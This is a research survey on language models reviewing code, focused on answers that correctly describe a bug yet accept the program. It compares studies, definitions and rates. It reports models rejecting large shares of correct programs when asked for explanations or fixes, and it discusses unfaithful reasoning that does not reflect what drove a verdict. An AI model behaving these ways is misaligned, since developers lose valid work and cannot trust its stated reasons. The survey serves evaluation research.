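# Language models that describe a bug correctly and then declare the code correct

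## What counts as a contradiction between reasoning and verdict

Large language models now review code as well as write it. A developer gives the model a program and a statement of what the program should do, and the model answers whether the program is correct, usually with reasons. The reasons should support the answer, but sometimes the model accurately describes a real bug and then declares the code correct. A developer who reads only the answer then ships a bug that the model had already described.

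Several research groups have studied outputs of this kind, using different names and slightly different definitions. These differences greatly affect the reported rates. One set of results from 2026 gives a rate of 4%, 8% or 27%, depending only on the denominator.

### The task and the model's answer

In a correctness judgment, the model decides whether a program meets its specification or has some stated property, such as always terminating. The verdict is the model's final label, such as correct/incorrect or safe/vulnerable. The explanation is the text the model shows in support of the verdict. A fix is a corrected version of the code, which some prompts also require.

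Jin and Chen (2026) wrote three prompts for this task in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. The simplest asks whether the code meets the requirement and allows only a yes or a no. Another asks for the same verdict followed by a short explanation. The longest asks for a verdict and, only if the verdict is no, an explanation and a fix. A model that follows the longest prompt exactly never explains a yes, so its response can't describe a bug in code it has accepted.

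Other prompts put the verdict last. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 C verification tasks. They told each model to go through the code step by step, keep track of the variables, and end with the exact words "Final answer: OKAY" or "Final answer: ERROR".

The order of the verdict and the explanation matters because a language model generates text from left to right, with each token depending on the ones before it. The verdict can therefore depend on the explanation only if the explanation comes first, and even then it may not. If the verdict comes first, the model may find the bug while writing the explanation, after it has already declared the code correct.

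A visible explanation may not include all the reasoning behind a verdict, because many current models write a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before the answer) that the user never sees in full. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (fragments of words), and developers can get a summary of them but not the raw text. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests to turn the reasoning off. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers receive only the final output by default but can ask for summaries of the model's thoughts. A "yes" in the first visible line may therefore come after a very long analysis. In that case, a prompt that asks for the verdict first controls only the layout of the visible answer, and a mismatch between the visible verdict and the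 visible explanation doesn't show what the hidden text contained.

### A loop that never ends

One of the C programs that Bayer and colleagues used is short enough to work through completely. Reduced to its core, it looks like this:

```
unsigned int x = any_value();
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

The starting value is arbitrary. The model must decide whether the program always terminates, meaning that every possible execution reaches the end.

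In C, arithmetic on unsigned integers works modulo $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of bits. The C reference page *Arithmetic operators* gives the relevant consequence: subtracting 1 from 0 yields UINT_MAX, the largest value the type can hold. With 32 bits, UINT_MAX is $2^{32} - 1$, or 4,294,967,295. So after $k$ passes through the loop the variable holds

$$x_k = (x_0 - 2k) \bmod 2^{32}.$$

Both $2k$ and $2^{32}$ are even, so neither the subtraction nor the wrapping changes parity, and $x_k$ is odd exactly when $x_0$ is odd. Zero is even, so an odd start never reaches zero. Starting from 5, for example, the variable goes to 3, 1, 4294967295, 4294967293 and down through the remaining odd numbers, returning to 5 after $2^{31}$ steps. An even start reaches zero after $x_0/2$ steps. The program halts on half of its inputs and loops forever on the other half, and a single odd input is enough to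 violate the property.

According to GNU's documentation on integer overflow, the C standard guarantees that unsigned integers wrap around on overflow, whereas signed overflow is undefined behavior, after which the program may do anything. A reviewer who writes "this wraps around" about unsigned arithmetic has described a legal operation, and identifies a bug only by also saying what goes wrong as a result.

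Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, gave the verdict OKAY after reasoning that was partly correct. It correctly wrote that an odd x eventually becomes 1 and that the next subtraction wraps around. But it gave the result of 1 − 2 as UINT_MAX − 1 instead of UINT_MAX. This error matters because UINT_MAX − 1 is even, and the loop would end from an even number. The model also wrote that repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number eventually reaches 0, but the result always stays odd.

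### What has to be true at once

A full contradictory acceptance requires a program with a real bug, an explanation that describes the bug correctly, and a verdict that accepts the program. Each condition takes some care to apply.

The bug has to be relevant to the question the model was asked. Bayer and colleagues instructed their models to answer OKAY if the property in question holds, even if the code has other problems. A model that points out a memory leak while judging termination, and then answers OKAY, has followed instructions. The bug also has to exist. If a model invents a fault in correct code and still accepts the code, its explanation and verdict conflict, but the verdict is right.

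Judging whether the explanation describes the bug correctly is harder, as the Mistral answer shows. The answer identifies the mechanism (wrapping) and the inputs that trigger it (odd ones), but it mentions that the loop could run forever only as a possibility, then argues against it. This is a dismissed fault, meaning that the explanation contains all or most of the fault along with a reason for not counting it.

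Bayer and colleagues also give a clearer example. A C program reserves 40 bytes for a structure and then writes 41 bytes into it. Devstral 2, another Mistral model, correctly worked out both sizes and identified the one-byte overrun. It then reasoned that the extra byte still lies on the stack, the memory area that holds local variables, so the program would not crash, and it called this acceptable. The question, however, was whether every access stays inside its object, and this write goes outside it even though the program may well not crash in practice.

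A dismissed fault can reasonably be counted as a contradiction or not, depending on what the reader checks. A reader who knows about the bug will see that the Devstral answer describes it plainly and then denies it in the verdict. A reader who checks only whether the explanation supports the verdict will find that it does, because the model argued for accepting the code, albeit badly. Jin and Chen used this narrower check. They had GPT-4o compare each verdict with its explanation and told it not to judge the code, so a well-argued dismissal would most likely pass as consistent. Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the bugs that models had missed, with one category for bugs that the model identified and then dismissed. They had no separate category for bugs that a model describes and then ignores without giving a reason. Rates from the two designs are therefore not interchangeable.

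### Neighboring cases

Contradictory rejection is the opposite case, in which the model rejects the code but gives an explanation that supports its correctness. Jin and Chen label the two directions separately, using "YES_but_negative" for acceptance with a critical explanation and "NO_but_positive" for rejection with a favorable one. Contradictory rejection wastes a developer's time, but anyone who reads the explanation can notice the error. With contradictory acceptance, anyone who reads only the verdict misses the bug. A single figure for "contradictions" that pools both directions is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

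A right verdict can also rest on wrong reasoning. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* with a C function that removes an entry from a cache. The function frees the entry's memory and then reads the entry's name for a log message, which is a use-after-free vulnerability. The model reported a use-after-free but placed it elsewhere, because an outdated comment wrongly suggested that a helper function had already freed the entry. An engineer who trusted this explanation would patch the wrong line. In the paper's manual audit, about 60% of correct vulnerability verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Similarly, in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests models as reviewers of hardware designs, Llama 3.3 70B labeled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41%. These outputs need not contain a contradiction, because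 a false explanation can still support the verdict.

Faithfulness is a separate question, about how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the verdict. The usual reference is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes their criterion that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It also warns the model against writing things that are not part of its true reasoning and against leaving out things that mattered for the answer.

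Reasoning can fail this standard even when every line agrees with its verdict. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat lies south of the river. The model correctly answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, but wrongly answered no to the second 126 times out of 200. When asked about the river, it reasoned from the hemispheres, but when asked about the salt flat, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning between places so far apart. Each explanation fits its own answer, so checking a single output for contradictions would find nothing. The problem is visible only when the two outputs are compared, because no stable rule of reasoning yields both answers.

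Arcuschin and colleagues list reasoning steps that contradict the final answer among the signs of unfaithfulness. This seems right for a model that describes a bug correctly and then declares the code correct. If the model writes that the loop never ends and then accepts the program, that sentence is not what produced the acceptance. A contradiction is therefore evidence against faithfulness, though agreement between explanation and verdict is only weak evidence for it. Arcuschin and colleagues are similarly careful about their own measure, treating consistent behavior as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation.

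### A formal definition

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, put the idea into symbols. They split a model's reasoning into steps and set $r_i = 1$ if step $i$ is correct and $r_i = 0$ if it isn't. They set $a = 1$ if the final answer is correct and $a = 0$ if it is wrong. An output is then self-contradictory if it belongs to at least one of these types:

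- Type 1, correct reasoning with a wrong answer: $r_i = 1$ for every $i$, and $a = 0$.
- Type 2, wrong reasoning with a correct answer: $r_i = 0$ for some $i$, and $a = 1$.
- Type 3, reasoning that contradicts itself: $r_i$ contradicts $r_j$ for some $i \neq j$.

The test questions are about pronouns rather than programs. In one, a guard is a fan of a writer because "he" writes the best romantic novels, and the model has to say who "he" is. The model correctly reasoned that the guard enjoys the writer's novels but then answered that "he" is the guard, which is an example of type 1.

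Applied to code, type 1 covers contradictory acceptance of a buggy program and contradictory rejection of a correct one, provided that every step of the explanation is true. This condition excludes dismissed faults almost by definition, because the dismissal is itself a wrong step. The Mistral answer contains two false steps and a wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues label this combination WW (wrong reasoning, wrong answer) and don't count it as self-contradictory.

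The definition is loose in another respect because it includes Type 2, the right verdict with wrong reasoning. Most people would sooner call this a lucky guess than a contradiction, and it makes up a large portion of the cases Liu and colleagues found. GPT-3.5's self-contradiction rate of 28% on one of their sets of 50 questions therefore can't be used to estimate how often correct reasoning ends in a wrong answer.

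### Errors and denominators

The false-positive rates in two of the papers can't be compared directly, because they measure opposite errors. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a buggy program that the model accepted. Bayer and colleagues treat a reported violation as the positive, so their "false positive" is a correct program that the model rejected, and their "false negative" is a buggy program that it accepted. It is clearer to call a verdict of "correct" on a buggy program a false acceptance, and a verdict of "incorrect" on a correct program a false rejection. If a model contradicts its own reasoning by accepting a program with a real bug, that is also a false acceptance. But most false acceptances may involve no contradiction, because the model never noticed the bug.

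The rate of contradiction depends on the denominator. In the analysis of failures by Bayer and colleagues, 14 models produced 6,994 outputs, about half of them on programs that violate the property in question. In 1,069 of those, the model wrongly accepted the program, and the judge model classified 292 of these false acceptances as cases where the model had identified the bug and dismissed it. Those 292 cases are 27% of the false acceptances, about 8% of the outputs on buggy programs, and about 4% of all outputs.

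All of these figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The share of missed bugs shows how many of them one could recover by reading the explanations of accepted programs. It is a poor way to rank models because it ignores how many bugs each one misses. On the same set of programs, a model that misses ten bugs, five of which it identifies but dismisses, scores 50%. A model that misses a hundred and dismisses thirty scores 30%, although it let six times as many identified bugs through. The share of buggy programs avoids this problem. The share of all outputs, which Liu and colleagues use, is closest to how often a user would see the contradiction, but it depends on how many of the programs are buggy. Bayer and colleagues deliberately balanced their tasks, but only about 20% of the tasks in the collection they drew from contain a violation. With that mix, the same behavior would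 give a rate below 2%.

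## Studies that read the explanations against a known fault

Comparing a model's verdict only with its explanation, as Jin and Chen did, can show that the two disagree, but it can't show whether the bug in the explanation exists. The reader has to know the bug beforehand to check that. Several groups have had a person or a language model compare each answer with what is known about the code. This can establish that a model described a real fault and then accepted the code, but it is slow, so the samples are small, and most of the models in them are now old.

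### Wrong verdicts with correct reasoning

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) published an early record of such cases in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. For their test framework, SecLLMHolmes, they wrote 48 short programs in C and Python. Half contain a security flaw, and the rest are patched versions of the same programs. They asked each model about every program with 17 prompts. Some prompts contained only the question, while others included an instruction to act as a security expert, a definition of the flaw or worked examples. This made 816 questions per model, although some models declined to answer a few.

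The grading was automatic but relied on reference explanations of about 100 words, which the researchers had written for every program. GPT-4 extracted the verdict from each answer and summarized the model's reasoning at the same length. Three measures then compared this summary with the reference: Rouge, which counts shared word sequences; the similarity between vectors that another model produced from the two texts; and GPT-4's judgment of whether the texts agreed. The reasoning counted as correct if it passed at least two of the three.

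The table gives the results for the five best models. The two "bison" models are versions of Google's PaLM 2.

| Model | Answers with reasoning | Wrong verdicts among them | Wrong verdicts with correct reasoning | Share of wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| chat-bison | 724 | 286 | 16 | 5.6% |
| codechat-bison | 680 | 287 | 21 | 7.3% |
| Code Llama 34B | 814 | 389 | 31 | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 788 | 284 | 25 | 8.8% |
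| GPT-4 | 810 | 184 | 16 | 8.7% |

In total, 109 of 3,816 explained answers combined correct reasoning with a wrong verdict, about 3% of all the answers and 8% of the wrong ones. GPT-4 gave far fewer wrong verdicts than the other models, but at least as large a share of its wrong verdicts came with correct reasoning. The counts are too small for the differences between models to mean much.

These figures are not a reliable measure of how often models describe a bug correctly and then declare the code correct. They also include cases where a model explained a patch correctly but still called the program vulnerable. The grading is noisy too. When Ullah and colleagues checked 100 examples by hand, they found seven in which two of the measures had agreed on a wrong result. If the same error rate held among the 1,430 wrong verdicts, it would produce about 100 spurious matches, nearly the total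 number reported. The error may be especially common among wrong verdicts, because an explanation that denies the flaw can closely resemble one that describes it. "The copy is bounded by the buffer size" and "the copy is not bounded by the buffer size" share almost all their words, so the wrong explanation could pass both similarity measures and be graded correct even if GPT-4 rejected it.

An example printed by Ullah and colleagues clearly shows the contradiction. A C program checks a command for semicolons, which a shell (the program that runs typed commands) uses to separate commands. The model, chat-bison, correctly wrote that the check ignores other special characters, such as |, $ and &&, and that command injection is therefore possible. An attacker could use && instead of a semicolon to run a second command. Under the heading "Decision", chat-bison then called the code safe from command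 injection. The answer is printed with gaps, and the missing text may include a justification, but the two statements still conflict.

This happened with one of the most helpful prompts, which told the model to act as a security expert, defined command injection and included a vulnerable example with its patch. So the model had enough information to understand the question.

Another pair of answers shows why a missing explanation is hard to interpret. When the researchers asked only whether a short file-reading function could dereference a null pointer, GPT-3.5 answered no without giving a reason. When the prompt led it through the steps of a security review, it identified that the code never checks whether the file failed to open, and it gave the correct verdict. The first answer was a false acceptance, but it included no explanation that the verdict could contradict, and the second answer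 showed that the model could find the bug.

### Misread code, faulty implications and contradictions

In *To Err Is Machine*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on SVEN, a collection of 386 vulnerable C and C++ functions from real projects, each with its fixed version. Every model did little better than guessing, with accuracy between 50% and 55% when averaged over vulnerable and fixed functions. Three of the researchers then independently read 300 explanations, covering the 100 shortest programs, and marked the errors in each. They agreed 86% of the time.

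The study found no error in 44% of the explanations. Misread code was by far the most common problem, affecting 43% of the explanations. Models had particular trouble with the checks that programmers add to prevent a fault. Of 159 explanations that discussed a bounds check or a null check, 80 were wrong about it. For instance, StarChat warned that a pointer might be null on one line, although the function had already handled that case three lines earlier.

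Steenhoek and colleagues counted errors of logic separately from misread code. They found 28, or 9% of the explanations, of which 14 were faulty implications and 14 were inconsistencies. A faulty implication is a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, though the premises may all be true and no two sentences need conflict. An inconsistency is a pair of statements that can't both be true.

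The Devstral answer from the previous section excused a one-byte overrun because the extra byte still lay on the stack. This is a faulty implication, since the premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. The chat-bison answer contains a contradiction, because code can't be both open to command injection and safe from it.

This affects who can find the error. Someone who knows nothing about shells can see that the two chat-bison statements contradict each other, but a reader needs to know what counts as an out-of-bounds write in C to see what is wrong with the Devstral answer. Most dismissals are probably of the second kind, which is harder to catch, because they rest on a faulty implication or a false premise.

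The sample contains no contradictory acceptances because Steenhoek and colleagues read only answers in which the model had called the function vulnerable. The 14 inconsistent answers could include contradictory rejections, but they could also include explanations that contradict themselves in ways unrelated to the verdict. The study therefore puts contradictory rejection at no more than 14 in 300 for these models and gives no figure for contradictory acceptance.

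A follow-up experiment in the same paper tested whether models judge code more accurately when they understand it better. The researchers used a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it, to mark every null assignment, null check and pointer dereference, and added these notes to the prompt. Code Llama, MagiCoder and Mistral made 15% to 70% fewer errors in recognizing the null checks, but their verdicts did not improve significantly. The models still missed 23% to 67% of the checks, which may fully explain the result, but Steenhoek and colleagues suspect that the next obstacle was reasoning about how the variables relate to one another. If so, a model can correctly repeat a relevant fact from its prompt and still fail to use it in its verdict.

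### Right verdicts with the wrong cause

The opposite mismatch, a correct verdict with incorrect reasoning, is much more common in these studies. In one example from Ullah and colleagues, a program replaces special characters with longer codes, so that & becomes the five characters `&amp;`. It rejects inputs of 32 characters or more and reserves $4 \times 32 + 1 = 129$ bytes for the result, which assumes that no character grows by more than a factor of four. An input of 26 ampersands needs 130 bytes and overflows the buffer. In one run, codechat-bison correctly called the program vulnerable but said it doesn't check the length of the input, which it does. In another run with the same prompt, the model called the program safe because a variable keeps track of the current position. The variable does track the position, but nothing stops it from going past the end of the buffer.

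Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, measured this mismatch on real software. They used the vulnerable and patched code for 114 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, giving 228 samples. People had verified each root cause. Ten models received each sample with two prompts, one of which named the type of vulnerability to look for. Each model had to give a verdict and state the root cause, and GPT-5 compared that cause with the verified one. The researchers checked 400 of these comparisons by hand and found that GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of those it had labeled a mismatch and 1.5% of those it had labeled a match.

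Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30%) came with a wrong cause. The share was 35% with the basic prompt and 26% with the prompt that named the vulnerability type.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assessed a function that formats network addresses. The function calls `strncpy`, which copies text up to a maximum length, and this call leads to a read past the end of a buffer. Claude correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed a later call to `sprintf` and praised the use of `strncpy` as good practice.

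Lu and colleagues also report F1 scores for detection and for reasoning. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of vulnerable samples that the model finds. For reasoning, a sample counts as found only if the model also names the right cause. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 60% to 65% on detection but only 29% to 50% on reasoning. The gap was widest for small models. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%.

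Part of this gap comes from the detection score, which is very generous on a set like this one. Half the samples are vulnerable, so a program that answered "vulnerable" every time would be right in half its alarms and find every vulnerable sample. Its F1 score would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 67\%,$$

which is higher than the scores of the three strong models. Plain accuracy is less flattering: the 2,394 correct verdicts are 52.5% of the 4,560 answers, on a task where a coin would get 50%. Many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky, and a lucky verdict needs an explanation from somewhere.

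This means that even a correct alarm, read without its explanation, is weak evidence that the model found the bug. A verdict of "safe" is also ambiguous, because the model may have missed the fault, noticed it and argued it away, or described it and then ignored it. Reading the explanation helps to separate these cases, but the explanation can also mislead. In this sample, about three in ten correct verdicts came with an explanation that gave the wrong cause.

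These scores don't reveal contradictory acceptance, because Lu and colleagues record a miss whenever a model accepts a vulnerable sample, whatever its explanation contains. Their rule for contradictory rejection is stranger. If a model calls patched code vulnerable but its reasoning matches the reference, they count the answer as correct on the grounds that the model understood the code. They found 14 such answers among the 400 they read by hand. Some of these models had raised a different concern about the code, which is reasonable. But a model that explains why the patch works and then calls the code vulnerable has contradicted itself, and its answer is still counted as correct.

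The share of correct verdicts with bad reasoning was 6% (145 of 2,386) in the counts from Ullah and colleagues, 30% in the study by Lu and colleagues, and about 60% in the hand audit by Hu and colleagues. This increase almost certainly reflects stricter standards rather than models getting ten times worse between 2023 and 2026. Ullah and colleagues accepted a summary similar to the reference, Lu and colleagues required the right root cause in real code, and Hu and colleagues counted any fabricated or unverifiable claim as bad reasoning.

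The figures also don't carry over to current models. Lu and colleagues tested ten models, the oldest being GPT-3.5 and the newest dating from 2025. In an exploratory test on a different set of 114 samples, they also tried two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which can look up other files in the repository. These reached reasoning scores of 78% and 81%. The test sets differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results suggest that anyone who wants a rate for today's tools would have to measure it again.

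### When the label is wrong

All these studies depend on knowing the right verdict, and the benchmark's verdict is sometimes wrong. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) found this while studying a related task in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*. They gave models two programs, often in different languages, and asked whether both produce the same output for every possible input. This is in effect a correctness judgment, with one program serving as the specification for the other. The programs were people's submissions to programming contests. Two solutions that had passed all the contest's tests formed an "equivalent" pair, and a passing and a failing solution formed a "non-equivalent" pair.

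The researchers ran OpenAI's o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs. Its verdict changed between runs for 162 pairs and differed from the label at least twice for 81. The researchers then asked for step-by-step reasoning on those 81, which corrected nine of the verdicts, and read the explanations for the remaining 72.

In 17 cases the model lacked a fact it needed. For example, it assumed that when a value occurs several times in a list, a library search function returns a particular position, although the function may return any of the matching positions.

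The largest group, with 38 cases, contains what Sun and colleagues call abstraction-level reasoning failures. In these cases the model had the necessary knowledge and recognized what the programs were doing, but failed to apply this when judging them. In 11 cases it identified that both programs used a similar algorithm but did not compare their behavior. In 21 it recognized the general approach but missed a detail of the execution. One such pair collects the prime factors of numbers. The model correctly wrote that both programs look for candidate divisors, but it missed that only one of them divides the number by each factor it finds. Given 14, that program divides by 2 and gets 7, which it can then add to its list.

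In these failures, the model's explanation omits the difference between the programs. The explanation agrees with the verdict, and both are wrong. These cases are easy to mistake for the contradiction this report covers, because the explanation can sound knowledgeable and discuss exactly the right part of the code.

In the other six abstraction-level cases, the model identified the relevant behavior but misunderstood it. In one, it correctly noticed that two pointers move left in one program and right in the other, but wrongly took this as proof that the programs behave differently. Here the model treated a harmless difference as a bug, which is the opposite of dismissing a real one.

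In the remaining 17 of the 72 cases, the model was right and the label was wrong. In four, the model found an input on which the two programs behave differently, although both had passed every contest test. In the other 13, the contest problem allowed several valid answers, and the two programs could print different ones. Both programs solve the problem, but they aren't equivalent under the definition in the prompt.

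Errors like these can make a consistent answer look self-contradictory. Liu and colleagues define one type of self-contradiction as a set of correct reasoning steps followed by a wrong answer. Suppose that o4-mini correctly describes an input on which two programs behave differently and concludes that they aren't equivalent. If the benchmark wrongly labels them equivalent, the answer is marked wrong and the output appears to fit this definition, even though the explanation and the verdict are both correct and agree with each other.

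In the results of Sun and colleagues, nearly half of o4-mini's 35 persistent disagreements with the label "equivalent" were errors in the benchmark, since all 17 cases must come from pairs with that label. The overall share of wrong labels is probably much smaller. The 17 cases are 1.9% of the 900 pairs, but the researchers looked only where the model disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any pair where both were wrong. A second researcher checked the classification of the cases, without a formal measure of agreement.

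Wrong labels also distort comparisons between models. When Sun and colleagues gave the 81 difficult pairs to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three models disagreed with the label on 24. They treat these 24 as intrinsically difficult, but some may be mislabeled pairs that all three models judged correctly.

The same thing can happen when a model accepts code. If a benchmark marks harmless code as vulnerable, a model may mention the suspicious line, correctly explain why it can't cause trouble, and accept the code. A grader who trusts the label will record that the model dismissed a real fault. SVEN, which Steenhoek and colleagues chose for its quality, has a reported label accuracy of 94%. A 6% error rate has little effect on a study in which half the verdicts are wrong, but it can badly distort the count of an event that occurs in about 3% of answers, because mislabeled programs will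 collect among the cases where good reasoning seems to lead to a bad verdict. A check that compares only the explanation and the verdict avoids this problem because it doesn't use the label.

Human readers make mistakes too, and one of the examples in Steenhoek and colleagues seems to contain one. A function multiplies two counts by the size of a pointer to work out how much memory it needs. An earlier check ensures that each factor is at most 32,767. GPT-4 warned that the result could still overflow a 32-bit integer. The researchers classified this as a misunderstood arithmetic operation, because by their calculation the largest possible product, with 8-byte pointers, is 0xfff80008 in hexadecimal, or 4,294,443,016, which just fits. But

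$$32{,}767 \times 32{,}767 \times 8 = 8{,}589{,}410{,}312,$$

about twice the largest 32-bit value. The number in the paper is what remains after the product has wrapped around. GPT-4's arithmetic was right, and its warning would be too if the memory allocator takes the size as a 32-bit number. With 4-byte pointers the product is 4,294,705,156, which does fit, and the warning would be a false alarm.

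## Experiments that compare verdict and explanation on correct and buggy versions of the same task

A test that uses only buggy code can't distinguish a model that finds bugs from one that rejects every program. To avoid this problem, Jin and Chen had five models judge both a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 short Python tasks, without running the code. A model that detects the bug should accept the correct solution and reject the buggy one.

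The tasks come from three public collections. HumanEval and MBPP contain small programming problems described in plain language, each with a reference solution and tests. QuixBugs contains 40 algorithms with known bugs. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1, all well behind today's best. Each model judged every program with each of Jin and Chen's three prompts: verdict only, verdict with explanation, and the longest, which also asks for a fix.

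### How a request for an explanation changes the verdict

The table shows error rates in percent, with the verdict-only prompt before the arrow and the prompt that also asks for an explanation after it. It omits QuixBugs, where one program changes an error rate by 2.5 points.

| Model | False acceptance, HumanEval | False rejection, HumanEval | False acceptance, MBPP | False rejection, MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
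| GPT-4o | 2.4 → 0.0 | 26.2 → 58.5 | 3.7 → 0.0 | 35.9 → 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5 → 7.3 | 25.6 → 23.2 | 10.3 → 11.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4 → 1.2 | 26.2 → 34.1 | 6.6 → 6.9 | 58.5 → 55.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 → 6.7 | 57.3 → 86.6 | 3.6 → 0.4 | 74.7 → 91.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 6.7 → 14.6 | 35.9 → 31.1 | 5.3 → 7.1 | 60.9 → 47.8 |

GPT-4o and Llama became much stricter. On MBPP, Llama rejected 99.6% of the buggy programs and 91.9% of the correct ones. Gemini barely changed, Claude rejected more correct code on HumanEval and slightly less on MBPP, and Mistral became more lenient on both. Jin and Chen write that more detailed prompts lead to more misjudgments, but when the prompt adds only a request for an explanation, this is true of just two of the five models.

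Asking for a fix as well had a more uniform effect. Compared with the explanation prompt, it raised the false rejection rate for every model except Llama, whose rate could hardly go higher. On MBPP, Mistral's rate rose from 48% to 74%, and GPT-4o's reached 88%. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 19 buggy MBPP programs and wrongly rejected 184 correct ones. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 correct ones, about 14 more false rejections for each additional buggy program it caught.

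Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The text attributes the 451 rejections to the request for an explanation, the same change that removed the false acceptances. But the table's 74.1% for that prompt corresponds to about 380 programs, and 451 matches the figure for the longest prompt. The text also gives Claude's false-rejection rate on HumanEval as 36.0% with either of the longer prompts, while the table gives 34.1% for the explanation prompt.

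A bigger discrepancy is that Jin and Chen report the longest prompt's error rates twice, the second time as the baseline for a filter that runs the fixes the models propose, and some of the rates differ considerably. Gemini's false-rejection rate on HumanEval is 34% in the first table and 25% in the second. Its verdict-only rate is 26%, so the longest prompt had no effect according to the second table. Claude's rate is 36% in one and 46% in the other. For GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral, the two tables roughly agree, and both show a large increase over the verdict-only prompt. The smaller shifts for Gemini and Claude may be noise.

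The absolute rejection rates are even less stable. The first version of the work, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), covered only correct code and reported that GPT-4o rejected 48% of the HumanEval solutions with the verdict-only prompt, nearly twice the later figure.

### Why a later explanation can't change an earlier verdict

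Jin and Chen suggest that asking for an explanation leads the models to audit the code more deeply, which makes them more conservative. This is hard to accept as it stands because their prompts ask for the verdict first, so the visible explanation didn't cause GPT-4o to reject twice as many correct programs.

The request itself may have caused this result, because the model reads the whole prompt before it writes the verdict. A prompt that mentions discrepancies and corrected code may suggest that there is something to correct. The model may also choose the verdict that is easier to justify at length, and a supposed bug is easier to write a paragraph about than the absence of one. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, but one could test them by keeping the request and asking for the explanation before the verdict.

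Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, ran a similar experiment on older models. Eight models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions with four prompts. One asked for a rating and a rationale, another for the rating alone, and a third had the model reason step by step before answering. The researchers compared the verdicts with test results using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, scored 0.17 on Java with the rationale, 0.16 without it, and 0.21 when it reasoned first. On Python the scores were 0.07, 0.05 and 0.10.

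In that study, asking for a rationale made hardly any difference, and having the model reason first helped only a little. This doesn't rule out a shift like GPT-4o's, since kappa can stay the same while false acceptances fall and false rejections rise. GPT-4-turbo leaned toward accepting Java functions and rejecting Python ones. With the reasoning-first prompt, it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the right ones, but on Python it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the right ones. A model's tendency to accept or reject therefore depends heavily on the code and may not carry over from one benchmark to another.

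The effect of asking for a fix has some support from a different kind of experiment. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) examines what happens when models repeatedly try to fix people's submissions to programming contests. If $C_t$ is the program after $t$ rounds, the repair rate and the damage rate are

$$\alpha = P(C_{t+1}\text{ correct} \mid C_t\text{ incorrect}), \qquad \beta = P(C_{t+1}\text{ incorrect} \mid C_t\text{ correct}).$$

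A model that recognized correct code and left it alone would have a damage rate of zero. In the experiment, the damage rate was similar to the repair rate when the models rewrote whole files, and substantially higher with the other editing format. The instruction to fix a program implies that it has a bug. Jin and Chen asked for a fix only after the model answered "no", so their prompt should bias models less strongly toward assuming a bug.

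### Correct code that may have bugs

These comparisons depend largely on the reference solutions being correct. With the verdict-only prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the reference solutions on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Either MBPP solutions are harder to judge or more of them are wrong.

A small pilot, *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), partly supports the second explanation. Three newer models from the same company, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, voted on clean programs and on versions with small inserted bugs. By majority vote, they rejected 5% of 40 clean HumanEval programs but 42% of 60 clean MBPP programs, and they caught nearly all the inserted bugs in both collections. Kadaboina examined the disputed cases and found that some MBPP reference solutions have real defects that the tests miss. However, Kadaboina alone made these assessments, and the overlap between the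 problems used to choose the prompt and those in the main test could also have contributed to the difference in rejection rates.

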